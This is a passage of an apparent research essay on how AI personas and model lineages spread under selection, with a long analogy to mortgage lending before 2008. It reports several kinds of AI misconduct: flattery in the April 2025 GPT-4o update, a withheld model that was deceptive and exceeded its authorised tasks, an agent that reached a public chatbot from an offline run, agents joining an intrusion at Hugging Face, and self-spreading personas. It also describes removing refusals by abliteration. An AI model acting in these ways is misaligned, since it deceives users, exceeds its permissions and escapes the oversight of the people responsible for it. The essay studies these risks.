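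Critics object that the parasite framing leaves out what users believe. One commenter on Lopez's post compared it to describing Christianity as a strange text that infects people and makes them build large halls to read it aloud in. Christians spread the Bible because they think it's true, and people who post spiral manifestos may think they are helping a sentient being in distress. Lopez answered that an infected ant might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. Another commenter replied that claims that help a text spread will become common whether or not they're true. Both sides can be right, because a false belief that chatbots are suffering may be what makes a text spread. Anyone who wants to predict which seeds will spread still has to study those beliefs.

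The essay *Persona Parasitology* treats text as the replicator. A critic objected that language models don't reproduce in Darwin's sense, since training shapes them and copies of their weights contain no errors. This is a good objection to treating GPT-4o as the parasite, but it is weaker against the essay's view, because users do edit the text as they pass it on.

Even so, a persona with some capacity to plan would be more worrying than a catchy text. *persona self replication experiment*, a report on a laboratory test with an "awakened" persona, argues that persona replication required at least GPT-4o's level of ability. GPT-4o could write mystical prose that persuaded some people to spread seeds, but it couldn't set up machine-learning software. The report predicts that personas on more capable models will need much less human help. A laboratory test can show that a persona is able to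 replicate, but not how often personas try to without being set up to do so.

### Predictions about transmission and harm

*Persona Parasitology* tries to make the comparison between personas and parasites testable. Biologists expect a parasite to harm its host less if it needs a healthy host to spread. The essay applies this idea to four routes by which personas could spread.

| Route | What spread requires of the user | Predicted harm to the user |
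|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | Keep returning for weeks or months | Low, perhaps even beneficial |
| Posts on public platforms | Stay well enough to post | Higher |
| Text that enters training data | Upload it once | Potentially highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No selection against harm |

The essay predicts that personas will each specialise in one way of spreading within a year or so. It also predicts that features which help a persona spread, such as a concern with its own continuity, will outlast decorative ones such as spirals. If AI companies suppress the personas, less recognisable ones should appear within months. Cases should also become either mild or severe, with fewer in between.

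According to the essay, selection on the personas is probably weak if they still look alike in late 2026, and the parasite comparison isn't much use if single personas mix several routes. Lopez's cases from 2025 often mixed them, since the same user might write seeds, run a forum and publish a manifesto for future training data. Whether a year is long enough for specialisation depends on the strength of selection. With one generation a week and a growth advantage of 10% per generation, a new type would go from 1% of personas to about 54% in 50 weeks. With an advantage of 1%, it would still be below 2%.

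The essay also concedes that users can freely combine pieces of different personas, which blurs the lineages, and that companies can replace the underlying model every few months. Parasites in nature rarely lose their whole host species so quickly.

### What happened after GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably that month. Many users grieved as if they had lost a friend and campaigned for the model's return, and OpenAI restored it within days. Users' attachment to a persona had made the model harder to withdraw, whether or not any persona had aimed at that.

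OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o again. In 2026 the moderator of r/ControlProblem, a Reddit forum on AI risk, estimated without counting that it was receiving between a third and a half as many posts of this kind as before. In December, someone rechecked a set of earlier cases and found that about half were still active. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* saw the near disappearance of new cases as the best evidence that GPT-4o's training had caused them, rather than a persona that could move between models.

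The decline fits that explanation, but moderators had also started removing such posts, and the novelty may have worn off. To separate these causes, researchers would need counts of new cases by model, before and after each change. The evidence from networks of AI agents is also reassuring so far. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start self-spreading messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no very successful ones. In their own simulated social network, the algorithm that had produced effective messages for private meetings produced no effective ones.

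### Different models as a barrier

If GPT-4o was unusually prone to spiral personas, its popularity exposed more people to them. Lopez's rough calculation assumes that it handled 65% of ChatGPT's queries. If its users had been spread across ten unrelated models, fewer would have used the susceptible one. Farmers who mix varieties of a crop rely on the same effect, because a disease that thrives on one variety lands more often on plants it can't infect.

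The agent experiments show how large the effect could be. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that a message spreads exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection per meeting. If only a fraction f of the agents run on a susceptible model, the average number of new infections from each infected agent is

R = meetings × p × f

With five meetings and the measured p of 0.55, R is 2.75 if every agent is susceptible, so the message spreads. If only a third are susceptible, R is 0.92 and the message dies out.

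A variety of models helps only if they differ in susceptibility. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the ideology of AI dominance in a coding team, agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted it, while those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. But the harmless ideologies spread on nearly all the models, and GPT-5.4 was about as open as Claude Haiku 4.5 to the messages that demanded an action. Models may share a susceptibility to anything that looks benign, as spiral personas usually do. The researchers expect a message to lose its content faster among varied agents, but they compared models one at a time and didn't measure spread through a mixture.

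People also weaken the barrier between models by moving personas across it. Lopez found that users often moved a persona from ChatGPT to another company's model, sometimes at the chatbot's suggestion, and that most large models could then sustain it. Personas may spread less easily between different models through training data. A commenter on her post cited research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The trait passed only between models with the same base.

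A variety of personas, unlike a variety of models, makes spread more likely. Suppose one seed in a hundred works on every model. Ten seeds have a 10% chance of including such a generalist, and 200 have an 87% chance. If the generalist has a 0.3 probability of infecting each agent it meets, its R over five meetings is 1.5, whatever the mix of models. In a uniform population, the specialist would outcompete it with an R of 2.75. In the population where only a third of agents are susceptible to the specialist, the specialist dies out and the generalist spreads, though more slowly than the specialist would have among identical agents.

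A mixture of models also makes a persona harder to withdraw, because no single company can retire all the models it runs on. Changing the models' instructions might be an easier protection. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' files, infection stopped almost completely, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message.

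## Which deployed AI lineages have gained users, copies and compute

Spiral personas left traces only where users posted about them. Lineages of AI models are easier to follow because many developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download them. A model's page can name the parent model it was made from, and the site counts downloads. These records help us judge whether systems with fewer limits on their behavior have spread faster.

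### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the public records of 1.86 million models to link them into family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. It compares models by their metadata, the short labels that record a model's licence, languages and task. Models in the same family had more similar labels than models picked at random, so these traits do pass down.

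Two models made from the same parent were also more like each other than like the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child changed a random tenth of its labels, it would differ from its parent in a tenth of them and from its sibling in nearly a fifth. The siblings must therefore have tended to change in the same ways, so the Price equation's transmission term for these traits is well away from zero.

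Licences changed in 15% of the 320,065 parent-child links, and 84% of the changes fit one ordering, broadly from restrictive to permissive. The licence of Google's Gemma models forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. When it changed, it most often became an Apache or MIT licence, which has no such clause, though dropping the clause may breach the original terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness may also explain some of the changes. About 30% of the derived models had descriptions marked as automatically generated, and developers who leave the description to a tool may not check the licence either.

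Users seem to have moved towards more restrictive licences, even though Laufer and colleagues found that licences loosen as models are adapted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that open-use licences account for a falling share of downloads and that licences with acceptable-use policies have mostly replaced them. Both findings can be true, as in Nettle's simulation, where selection favoured complicated songs while learners kept simplifying them. The 2025 study also found that only 7% of downloads go to models two or more steps removed from an original, so much of the loosening may take place in branches with few users.

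Neither result is much evidence about how the models behave. A licence restricts the people who use a model, and people who download a model with an acceptable-use policy probably choose it for its quality. Laufer and colleagues also used a single snapshot. They studied how traits change between parent and child models, and did not test whether models with looser licences have more descendants.

### Models that no longer refuse

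Models with their refusals removed are more relevant to the question. Developers train most published chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and other people then undo that training. One method, abliteration, finds the direction in a model's internal activity that produces refusals and deletes it from the weights. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models and five ordinary ones on 50 unsafe prompts, including requests for election disinformation and criminal instructions. On average, the ordinary models complied with 19% of the prompts and the modified ones with 80% (74% in an earlier version of the study).

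The number of uncensored open-weight models has grown quickly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. In late 2025 a tool called Heretic made it possible to create one with a single command, and monthly output rose from about 89 models to about 338. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

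Part of that tenfold increase comes from the growth of Hugging Face itself. The site had about 700,000 models in June 2024 (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*) and over 2 million in September 2025, according to Sokhansanj. At that pace it would have grown about fivefold between mid-2024 and May 2026, so abliterated models would have roughly doubled their share, a growth advantage of about 0.03 a month. This figure is probably too high for uncensored models as a whole, since abliteration was new in 2024 and took over from older methods.

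Most of these models descend directly from constrained ones. Removing the refusals from a Qwen model is a mutation, because a constrained lineage then has an unconstrained child. Heretic raised the mutation rate. A higher mutation rate can make a trait more common even if models with it leave no more descendants than others do, as Harris pointed out for power-seeking.

The copies made afterwards are better evidence of spread. Volunteers compress uncensored models to run on home computers and upload the results. 10a Labs found 8,164 of these repackaged versions, or 2.4 for each original, but it has no matching figure for ordinary models. One producer, huihui-ai, made 192 originals that others repackaged about 1,800 times, roughly nine each, while the remaining originals averaged about two. Since all of them are uncensored, the difference must have another cause, such as the choice of parent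 model or the producer's reputation.

### Downloads and use

By September 2025, the 8,608 uncensored repositories in Sokhansanj's dataset had 43.1 million downloads in total, though figures were missing for about a tenth of them. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Lin and colleagues found 25 uncensored models with more than a million downloads each, but they count any model without safeguards as uncensored. The most popular on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads but never had moderation, so its popularity is not evidence that removing safeguards helps a model spread.

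A small share could also mean that uncensored models are in the early stage of an invasion. To find out, researchers would have to compare the monthly downloads of uncensored models with those of their parents, and none of these studies does so.

Downloads are also a rough guide to use. One person may download the same model many times, while a company that serves a model to thousands of customers may download it once. Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many providers, and found one uncensored model among 529. That suggests uncensored models had very little of the computing power that people rent through such services. Most of their use is on private computers, where nobody can measure it. Some of their use does earn money, though. Lin and colleagues mention Muah.AI, an application with a reported 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month.

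Some uncensored lineages seem to have been more successful than others because they were more convenient. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models, a quarter of them explicitly malicious. People were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began months before Heretic appeared and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command. The Dolphin family powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Similarly, the gyms' obstinate agents spread because the gyms were opening branches.

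These lineages are harder to withdraw than a company's own chatbot. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models had spread from Hugging Face to other platforms. Triangle104, an account responsible for 11% of the repackaged versions, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere, but it reports no count made after the account disappeared. According to Michigan Public, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, is working to keep the tool available even if platforms take abliterated models down.

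None of this is evidence about power-seeking, because doing more of what a user asks, as a model without refusals does, is different from going beyond the request. Removing refusals might still affect power-seeking, since it changes other traits. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft study, compared Gemma and Qwen models with abliterated versions, which had their refusals removed. The abliterated versions bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 7 for Qwen. Gemma also became less confident, while Qwen became more confident. Because confidence moved in opposite directions in the two model families, these results give little basis for predicting how abliteration affects overreach.

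### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies that keep their models' weights private publish far less, but in one episode users' approval favoured a harmful trait. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. The updated model endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI described the causes in a post the following week. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another signal that had limited flattery. In a trial before release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured flattery, and OpenAI released it.

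This matches the case of a company that picks the best of several versions without a safety test. Flattery tended to get high ratings from users, so choosing on ratings produced more of it. This required no rival company or second lineage, because the change took place between two versions of one product. The change reached a very large number of users within days, so it skipped the stage when a rare variant may die out by chance.

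OpenAI began withdrawing the update about three days after completing the release. It could act that fast because it controlled every copy and because the fault was obvious, with users posting absurd examples. Users would not have complained in this way about an agent that quietly collected data it didn't need, and copies of a downloadable model would have stayed on people's computers.

### Developers that loosened limits and developers that enforced them

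Competition can also affect the rules companies set for themselves. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The pledge would still bind a developer far ahead of everybody else, but not one with several close rivals, so the number of competitors matters directly. This is probably the best real example of variety among developers weakening a constraint. But the change was to a condition in a company's policy, and it doesn't show that Anthropic's models became more power-seeking or that the company has since skipped a pause that the old rule would have required.

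Seven months later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the company's own testing found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes inaccurate about what it had done, and prone to going beyond its authorised tasks. This behaviour is close to power-seeking as defined here, and OpenAI removed the variant before any customer could choose it. Anthropic, a rival developer, released a new model on the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

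The tests also give a real example of traits that occur together. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to slack off when a task became hard, and that OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and avoiding unauthorised actions. One model is too little evidence to establish how strongly persistence and overreach are correlated, or whether better training could break the correlation.

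The withdrawal did not end the lineage. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI plans to train the same base model further for later GPT-6 versions. If the next version passes testing, training may have removed the overreach, which would be a benefit from the transmission term. The model may instead behave better only when tested, in which case the fault will have survived the withdrawal.

We know about these two decisions because they made news. Companies rarely announce that they shortened a safety test to meet a launch date or dropped a bad version in the first week of testing. The two cases can show that competition sometimes leads developers to loosen limits and that developers sometimes enforce them to their own disadvantage, but they can't show which happens more often.

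### Copying without a human decision

All of these lineages still depend on people. Somebody uploads each model to Hugging Face, or sets up a program that does, and a company decides which version its customers get. In places, people are doing less of this work. The account mradermacher, which is responsible for 36% of the repackaged uncensored models, runs a semi-automated pipeline that takes public requests. Another account has converted more than 26,000 models, only a minority of them uncensored, which is too many for anyone to examine individually. This kind of copying passes on whatever traits a model has, as long as somebody wants the model.

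Evidence that AI systems can copy themselves comes mainly from researchers' tests, including those that Müller and colleagues cite. There is no well-documented case of a lineage keeping itself running outside a laboratory for long without human help. This absence is only moderately reassuring, because download counts would not include copies on private machines.

Agents have got past their restrictions during training and testing, which is one of the abilities they would need to copy themselves independently. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent meant to work offline reached a public chatbot, though it did not copy itself. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra.

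The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was larger, and it too involved no reproduction. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in that OpenAI evaluation took part, and Brennan and colleagues note that investigators also recorded refusals and restraint. Behavior therefore varied even among agents that were nearly identical copies.

However, the variation was probably not heritable. Copies of one model differ because of chance and because each has read different messages. If OpenAI had started 1,200 new agents from the same weights in the same conditions, a similar proportion would probably have joined, regardless of which agents joined the first time. Selection could have acted only if somebody had preserved what distinguished the participants, for instance by training the next model on their records. The episode is more relevant to hedging, because one model's shared tendencies led more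 than half of a large population to do the same harmful thing.

### Measuring descent, traits and growth together

To test whether power-seeking lineages grow faster than others, a researcher needs to know which system descends from which, how each behaves, and how fast each spreads. Each of the main studies of published models lacks at least one of these.

| Study | Descent | Traits | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
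| Laufer and colleagues | Parent recorded for each model | Licence, languages and task | Family growth, not related to traits |
| Sokhansanj | Model family | Compliance with unsafe requests, in 20 models | Total downloads at one date |
| 10a Labs | Originals and repackaged copies | Uncensored or not, as judged by GPT-5 | Number of copies and applications |
| Lin and colleagues | Links between models and datasets | Uncensored or not, mostly inferred from those links | Total downloads |

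*The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks both descent and growth, using the parent listed on each model's page and daily snapshots of downloads. But its count of derived models excludes re-uploads in formats for running models locally, such as GGUF. More than half of the uncensored models that Sokhansanj identified use GGUF, so the best records of growth miss many of these models.

Researchers could fill this gap without any company's cooperation by pairing each abliterated model with an ordinary fine-tune of the same parent, released in the same month and the same formats, and tracking downloads of both for a year. Matching the formats matters because of what happened with Ollama. They would also have to test both models as agents with more access than the task needs.

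Even if companies published usage figures for private models, the figures could mislead, because outsiders see only the versions that were released. Suppose that half of all new agents are useful and, independently, half overreach. A company releases every agent except those that overreach and aren't useful. All the released agents that overreach are then useful, compared with only half of the restrained ones. The overreaching agents will gain customers faster, and an observer will conclude that overreach attracts customers, although it adds nothing to an agent's appeal. Correcting this mistake requires test results for the agents that were held back, which only the company has.

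## Competition among lenders before the 2008 financial crisis

A 1975 law requires most American mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to publish records of their lending, including the applications they turned down, whereas AI companies don't have to publish anything about the model versions they hold back. Economists have combined the lending records with data on defaults and bank failures, which makes the years before 2008 the best-documented case of rival institutions gradually taking on more risk.

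In the years before the crisis, lenders gave more and larger mortgages to people who could keep up the payments only if house prices kept rising. When prices fell, many borrowers defaulted, and the losses spread to the banks and investors that had bought or financed the loans. The riskiest loans were mostly subprime, meaning they went to people with weak or short credit histories. *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, notes that estimates of the amount of subprime lending vary because the industry had no consistent definition of the term. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) puts subprime at 9% of new mortgage lending in 2000 and 20% in 2006.

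Lenders differed in how strictly they kept to limits, and they competed for customers, staff and money. The case can therefore show when competition rewards those who loosen their limits, although taking risks with loans isn't power-seeking.

### Profits now and losses later

A new mortgage brings in fees and interest at once, whereas a default may take years to happen. It may not happen at all while house prices are rising, because a borrower in trouble can sell the house or refinance. A lender with loose standards therefore looks like a well-run lender until prices stop rising.

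Suppose that a loose lender earns 3 percentage points a year more than a careful one in ordinary years but loses 40 points more in a housing bust, and that a bust has a 10% chance of starting in any year. Loose lending is then worse by 1.3 points a year on average. But the chance of five years without a bust is 59%, so an investor who compares five-year records will usually prefer the loose lender. Able staff will too, if their bonuses depend on this year's profits. If all this gives the loose lender a growth advantage of 0.2 a year, its market share grows from 10% to 31% in seven years under the logistic formula. The careful lender may lose its customers, its best staff and its chief executive before a bust shows that its policy was better.

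This result depends on the delay. If accounting rules made the loose lender subtract its expected loss of 4 points each year, it would report lower profits than its careful rival in every ordinary year, and investors would have no reason to move their money to it.

The economist Raghuram Rajan gave a similar warning at a conference of central bankers three years before the crash. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) explained that bankers had once been extremely conservative because a run by depositors could ruin them, while their salaries gave them little to gain from a good year. Limited competition also guaranteed shareholders a steady profit. This system was safe but inefficient, and it gave depositors and borrowers little choice. In the newer, more competitive system, investors compared managers with their peers. Rajan argued that this encouraged managers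 to take hidden risks that pay well in most years and very rarely cause severe losses. It also encouraged them to copy one another, since a manager who loses money along with everybody else attracts less blame.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied for the optimists in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, the belief that private interest and technological change would serve the public well in a stable economy.

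Later work supports Rajan's point about the loss of steady profits. *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking* (Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen, 2019) studied how American states opened their banking markets. Competition raised what banks had to pay depositors and cut their margins. The banks responded by taking more risk, and other banks became more likely to buy them.

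Some lenders saw the danger and carried on. National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report* quotes a September 2004 letter in which Angelo Mozilo, the head of Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, warned his executives of a "clear deterioration" in the quality of loans at Countrywide and its rivals, with possibly catastrophic consequences. Less than a year later, according to a passage from the Commission's report in emptywheel's *Working Thread on FCIC Report* (2011), the company's executives foresaw a "financial and reputational catastrophe" and still did not stop. Boudry and Friederich expect human foresight to keep AI development from proceeding like blind selection, but foresight did not change what Countrywide did.

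Many lenders could also avoid the losses by selling their loans to investors. In the average metropolitan area, lenders sold 46% of new loans within a year. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that lenders turned down fewer applicants where they sold more of their loans. Much of the harm fell on others, as it does when agents collect data they don't need.

### What new rivals did to lending standards

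Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, economists at the International Monetary Fund, studied more than 50 million mortgage applications from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. They measured lending standards mainly by the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turned down. This rate is a poor way to compare lenders because it depends on who applies. Subprime lenders denied 50% of applications on average and prime lenders 18%, because they had different applicants and not because subprime lenders were stricter. The economists therefore tracked changes within each area over time and adjusted for incomes, unemployment, house prices and nationwide changes.

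In the subprime market, lending standards fell as competition grew. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of lenders in an area lowered subprime denial rates by 3 percentage points, and a one-standard-deviation increase in applications, the economists' measure of the lending boom, lowered them by 4 points. Late payments later rose most in the areas where applications had grown fastest. The results held when the economists adjusted for changes in who was applying, though they had no data on credit scores.

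In the prime market, the number of lenders had no significant effect. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues suggest this is because prime borrowers have public credit histories, so a lender can judge an applicant without wondering what its rivals know. If they are right, adding competitors lowers standards mainly where quality is hard to observe.

They also found that established subprime lenders denied fewer applicants where lenders new to the area received a larger share of applications. The newcomers could borrow at 2.7%, against 2.9% for the established lenders, and the economists think the established lenders lowered their standards to compete. The newcomers' advantage had nothing to do with recklessness, but it led the established lenders to take more risk.

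Economic theory doesn't always predict that competition loosens lending standards. Applicants whom one lender turns down can try the next, so more lenders can mean a worse pool of applicants for each. If each lender's checks miss a bad applicant 10% of the time, independently, a bad applicant who can try ten lenders has a 65% chance of getting a loan. A careful lender should therefore become stricter as rivals arrive, and in the mortgage market as a whole, established lenders did deny more applicants when newcomers took a larger share. In the subprime market, they denied fewer. Repeated attempts matter for AI too, even if no system's standards loosen, because a user whom one system refuses can try nine others.

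The findings about newcomers come from the 2009 draft. The summary of the version Dell'Ariccia and colleagues published in 2012 emphasizes growth in demand for credit, and adds that lenders in fast-growing areas paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. Akins, Li and colleagues, however, found in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* that banks facing less competition took more risks and were more likely to fail in the crisis. They note that untested banks entering after deregulation may cause temporary instability, even if strong competition is safer once the market has settled. Competition among established firms may therefore reduce risk while a sudden wave of entrants raises it, and AI markets currently look more like the second case.

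### The 2004 exemption for national banks

Before 2004, many states had laws against predatory lending. These laws restricted loan terms such as prepayment penalties (fees for paying off a mortgage early) and negative amortization (monthly payments that don't cover the interest, so the debt grows). In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, exempted those banks from the state laws. State banks, credit unions and independent mortgage companies still had to obey them, so in effect a minimum standard now applied to only some of the competing lenders.

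Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing the two groups of lenders before and after the exemption within the same county and month, so that changes in local demand would affect both. In the working paper, national banks became about 14% more likely than other lenders to charge prepayment penalties. About 30% of all loans in the sample carried these penalties. National banks also moved to riskier customers, with credit scores about 40 points lower on average. Poorly performing banks were the most likely to use their new freedom.

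The lenders that still had to obey state law changed too, becoming 7% more likely to offer adjustable-rate mortgages and 4% to 5% more likely to offer loans that let borrowers put off repaying the principal. State law did not restrict these features. The changes occurred only in counties where national banks had held a large share of the market. In the more competitive counties, these lenders' loans became 3.5% more likely to default.

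In the published version of the study, *Partial deregulation and competition*, Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019) also compared national banks in states with such laws to those in states without them, and again found more prepayment penalties after the exemption. Rivals drew borrowers into the riskier loans with teaser rates, which are low only for an initial period.

The state laws seem to have had some effect while they applied. *Preemption Effect*, a separate analysis of the same event, found that default risk on refinanced loans often rose more at the exempted lenders than at independent mortgage companies that remained under the laws. But the laws limited only particular loan features, and the lenders still bound by them competed on features the laws didn't cover.

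Di Maggio and colleagues estimate that the exemption's direct effect on national banks explains about 10% of the rise in predatory features, which suggests that most of the change in loan terms would have happened without it. In a Columbia Business School press article, Di Maggio cites a companion study of local booms and busts and says that national banks and deregulation played "a pivotal role" in triggering the crisis.

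### Risk that stays with the bank

Selection can favour risky lenders over several years only if they stay risky. The 1998 crisis, when Russia defaulted on its debt, a large hedge fund nearly collapsed and bank shares fell sharply, offers a test. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) examined whether banks' losses in that crisis predicted their losses in the 2008 crisis, using 347 American banks that existed in both 1998 and 2006.

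Banks that did badly in 1998 generally didn't do better in the next crisis, as they might have if they had learned from the experience. For each percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost an extra 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. The effect came from the worst performers. The fifth of banks with the largest losses in 1998 did about 23 points a year worse in 2007 and 2008 than the fifth with the smallest, or 17 points after adjusting for size, debt and other characteristics. The groups in between hardly differed.

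The worst performers were also more likely to fail. By the end of 2009, 26 of the 347 banks (7.5%) had failed. Banks whose 1998 returns were one standard deviation lower were about 5 percentage points more likely to fail.

The pattern was just as strong at banks that had changed their chief executive between the crises, so it doesn't seem to depend on one person's appetite for risk. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012) describe the published findings as consistent with a lasting risk culture, or with a business model that makes a bank sensitive to crises. In the terms used for AI, the trait was heritable at the firm level.

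Some banks did learn from the 1998 crisis. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs executive who remembered it and in 2004 got permission to borrow for longer periods, so that the firm would depend less on short-term funding. They also quote the head of Lehman Brothers, who said in March 2008, six months before the firm went bankrupt, that it had learned "a ton" in 1998.

The study leaves out banks that disappeared between 1998 and 2006, and it finds the effect only among the larger half of the banks in its sample. Still, it bears directly on selection, because the banks that did badly in both crises had grown faster in the three years before each one and relied more on short-term funding. Fast growth and fragility went together, which is the positive covariance that the argument against variety depends on.

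### Selection, imitation and shared incentives

The lending market became riskier in three ways that look alike in the averages.

Selection raised the share of lenders that were already risky. From 2004 onwards, about 10.5% of subprime loans in the average area were at least 60 days late. If the figure for prime loans was around 1%, the growth of subprime from 9% to 20% of lending would have added about one more late loan per hundred loans, even if no lender had changed its standards.

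Established lenders loosened their own standards by imitating competitors. Established subprime lenders denied fewer applicants after newcomers arrived, and state banks offered riskier loans near national banks, so average lending standards could fall without any lender losing market share. In the average area and year, newcomers took 8% of subprime applications and denied 47% of them, while established lenders denied 51%. The newcomers' lower denial rate would therefore have reduced the average by only about 0.3 points a year, compared with the 3-point drop that came with a larger number of competitors. This suggests that most of the change took place inside existing firms, though the estimate is crude because newcomers may have attracted different applicants.

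In the Price equation, this imitation belongs to the transmission term, as retraining does. But it depends on having a competitor to copy or fear, unlike a change a developer would make without rivals. Counting only changes in market share would leave out much of the effect of competition.

All lenders faced rising house prices and investors eager to buy loans, which would have pushed each of them towards risk even without competitors. In testimony on the House Financial Services Committee's website, Peter Wallison, who dissented from the Commission's report, complained that the majority had not properly investigated housing policy and the government-sponsored companies that bought mortgages. If housing policy was the main cause, differences among lenders matter less. Comparisons between counties can't show whether it was, because a national policy affects every county.

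Expected bailouts also gave banks a shared incentive to be alike. According to VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, governments are likely to rescue banks that fail together, so each bank has a reason to take the same risks as the others. A bank also ignores the danger its similarity creates for others. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested whether risk persisted most strongly in the largest banks, those with over $50 billion in assets, as it might have if these banks had counted on a rescue, and found that it did not.

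### Many banks, but similar ones

More than 90% of the banks in the 1998 study survived to the end of 2009 or merged on decent terms, and some careful lenders did well, so variety worked by a simple count. But the failures included Washington Mutual, Countrywide and Bear Stearns, and banks in the sample lost value at an average of about 31% a year, including many that had made few bad loans.

In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, who had studied the stability of food webs, looked to ecology for an explanation. They observed that banks had developed complicated instruments to raise their own returns at seemingly little risk, with essentially no attention to the effect on the whole system. According to Collins's summary of their argument in *Banking as an ecosystem*, banks became alike because each one diversified.

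In a hypothetical example, three banks can invest in three kinds of asset, each with a 10% chance of collapsing in a given year, independently of the others. A bank fails if more than half of its assets collapse.

| | Each bank holds one kind of asset | Every bank holds a third of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 2.8% |
| Average number of failures a year | 0.30 | 0.08 |
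| Chance that all three fail together | 0.1% | 2.8% |

A supervisor who examines the banks one at a time will prefer the second arrangement because each bank is safer, even though the chance of losing the whole system is 28 times higher. The three banks provide no more hedging than one would. Collins notes that regulators usually try to keep each institution's chance of failure below some threshold, and that Haldane and May saw merit in making diversity across banks a goal in itself.

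Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* quotes one critic, the physicist Neil Johnson, who wanted rigorous statistical validation of any such analogy before anyone based policy on it. The need for validation is even stronger for an analogy between mortgage lenders and AI systems.

### What carries over to AI lineages

The delay between gain and loss is probably the feature of the lending case that applies best to AI. An agent that keeps every password it finds will finish its work faster this quarter, but the theft this makes possible may happen two years later at another company. If developers release a new version every three months, they will have chosen a successor eight times before the loss appears. The lending case is a poor guide where harm shows up quickly, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

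Competition loosened lending standards in the subprime market but not in the prime market, which suggests that adding AI developers is less dangerous when customers can check how an agent behaves. A public record of each agent's unauthorised actions would help customers judge agents, somewhat as credit histories helped lenders judge prime borrowers. Without one, a careful developer may have to lower its standards to match a careless rival's. A developer's habits may also outlast any particular model or chief executive, as banks' habits did.

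AI developers could also become similar to one another, as banks did. If they all make their models safer by training on the same data and passing the same tests, each model may fail less often, but all the models may fail at the same time.

Other parts of the comparison don't carry over to AI. A risky loan can't resist its lender, and a failing bank can't copy itself to avoid closure. Regulators shut down 15 of the 26 failed banks in the 1998 study, but they might not be able to shut down an AI lineage that had gained access to critical systems or whose weights anyone could download. Banks also lend to one another and own similar assets, so one failure can directly cause others. AI lineages don't owe each other money, although they may depend on the same cloud provider.

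A fall in house prices exposed thousands of bad loans at once and ended the advantage of the lenders that had made them. Power-seeking by AI agents might instead cause many small harms that nobody connects. No single event would then expose the problem, and loose AI lineages could keep growing for much longer than loose lenders did.

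## When selection overtakes the protection that variety gives

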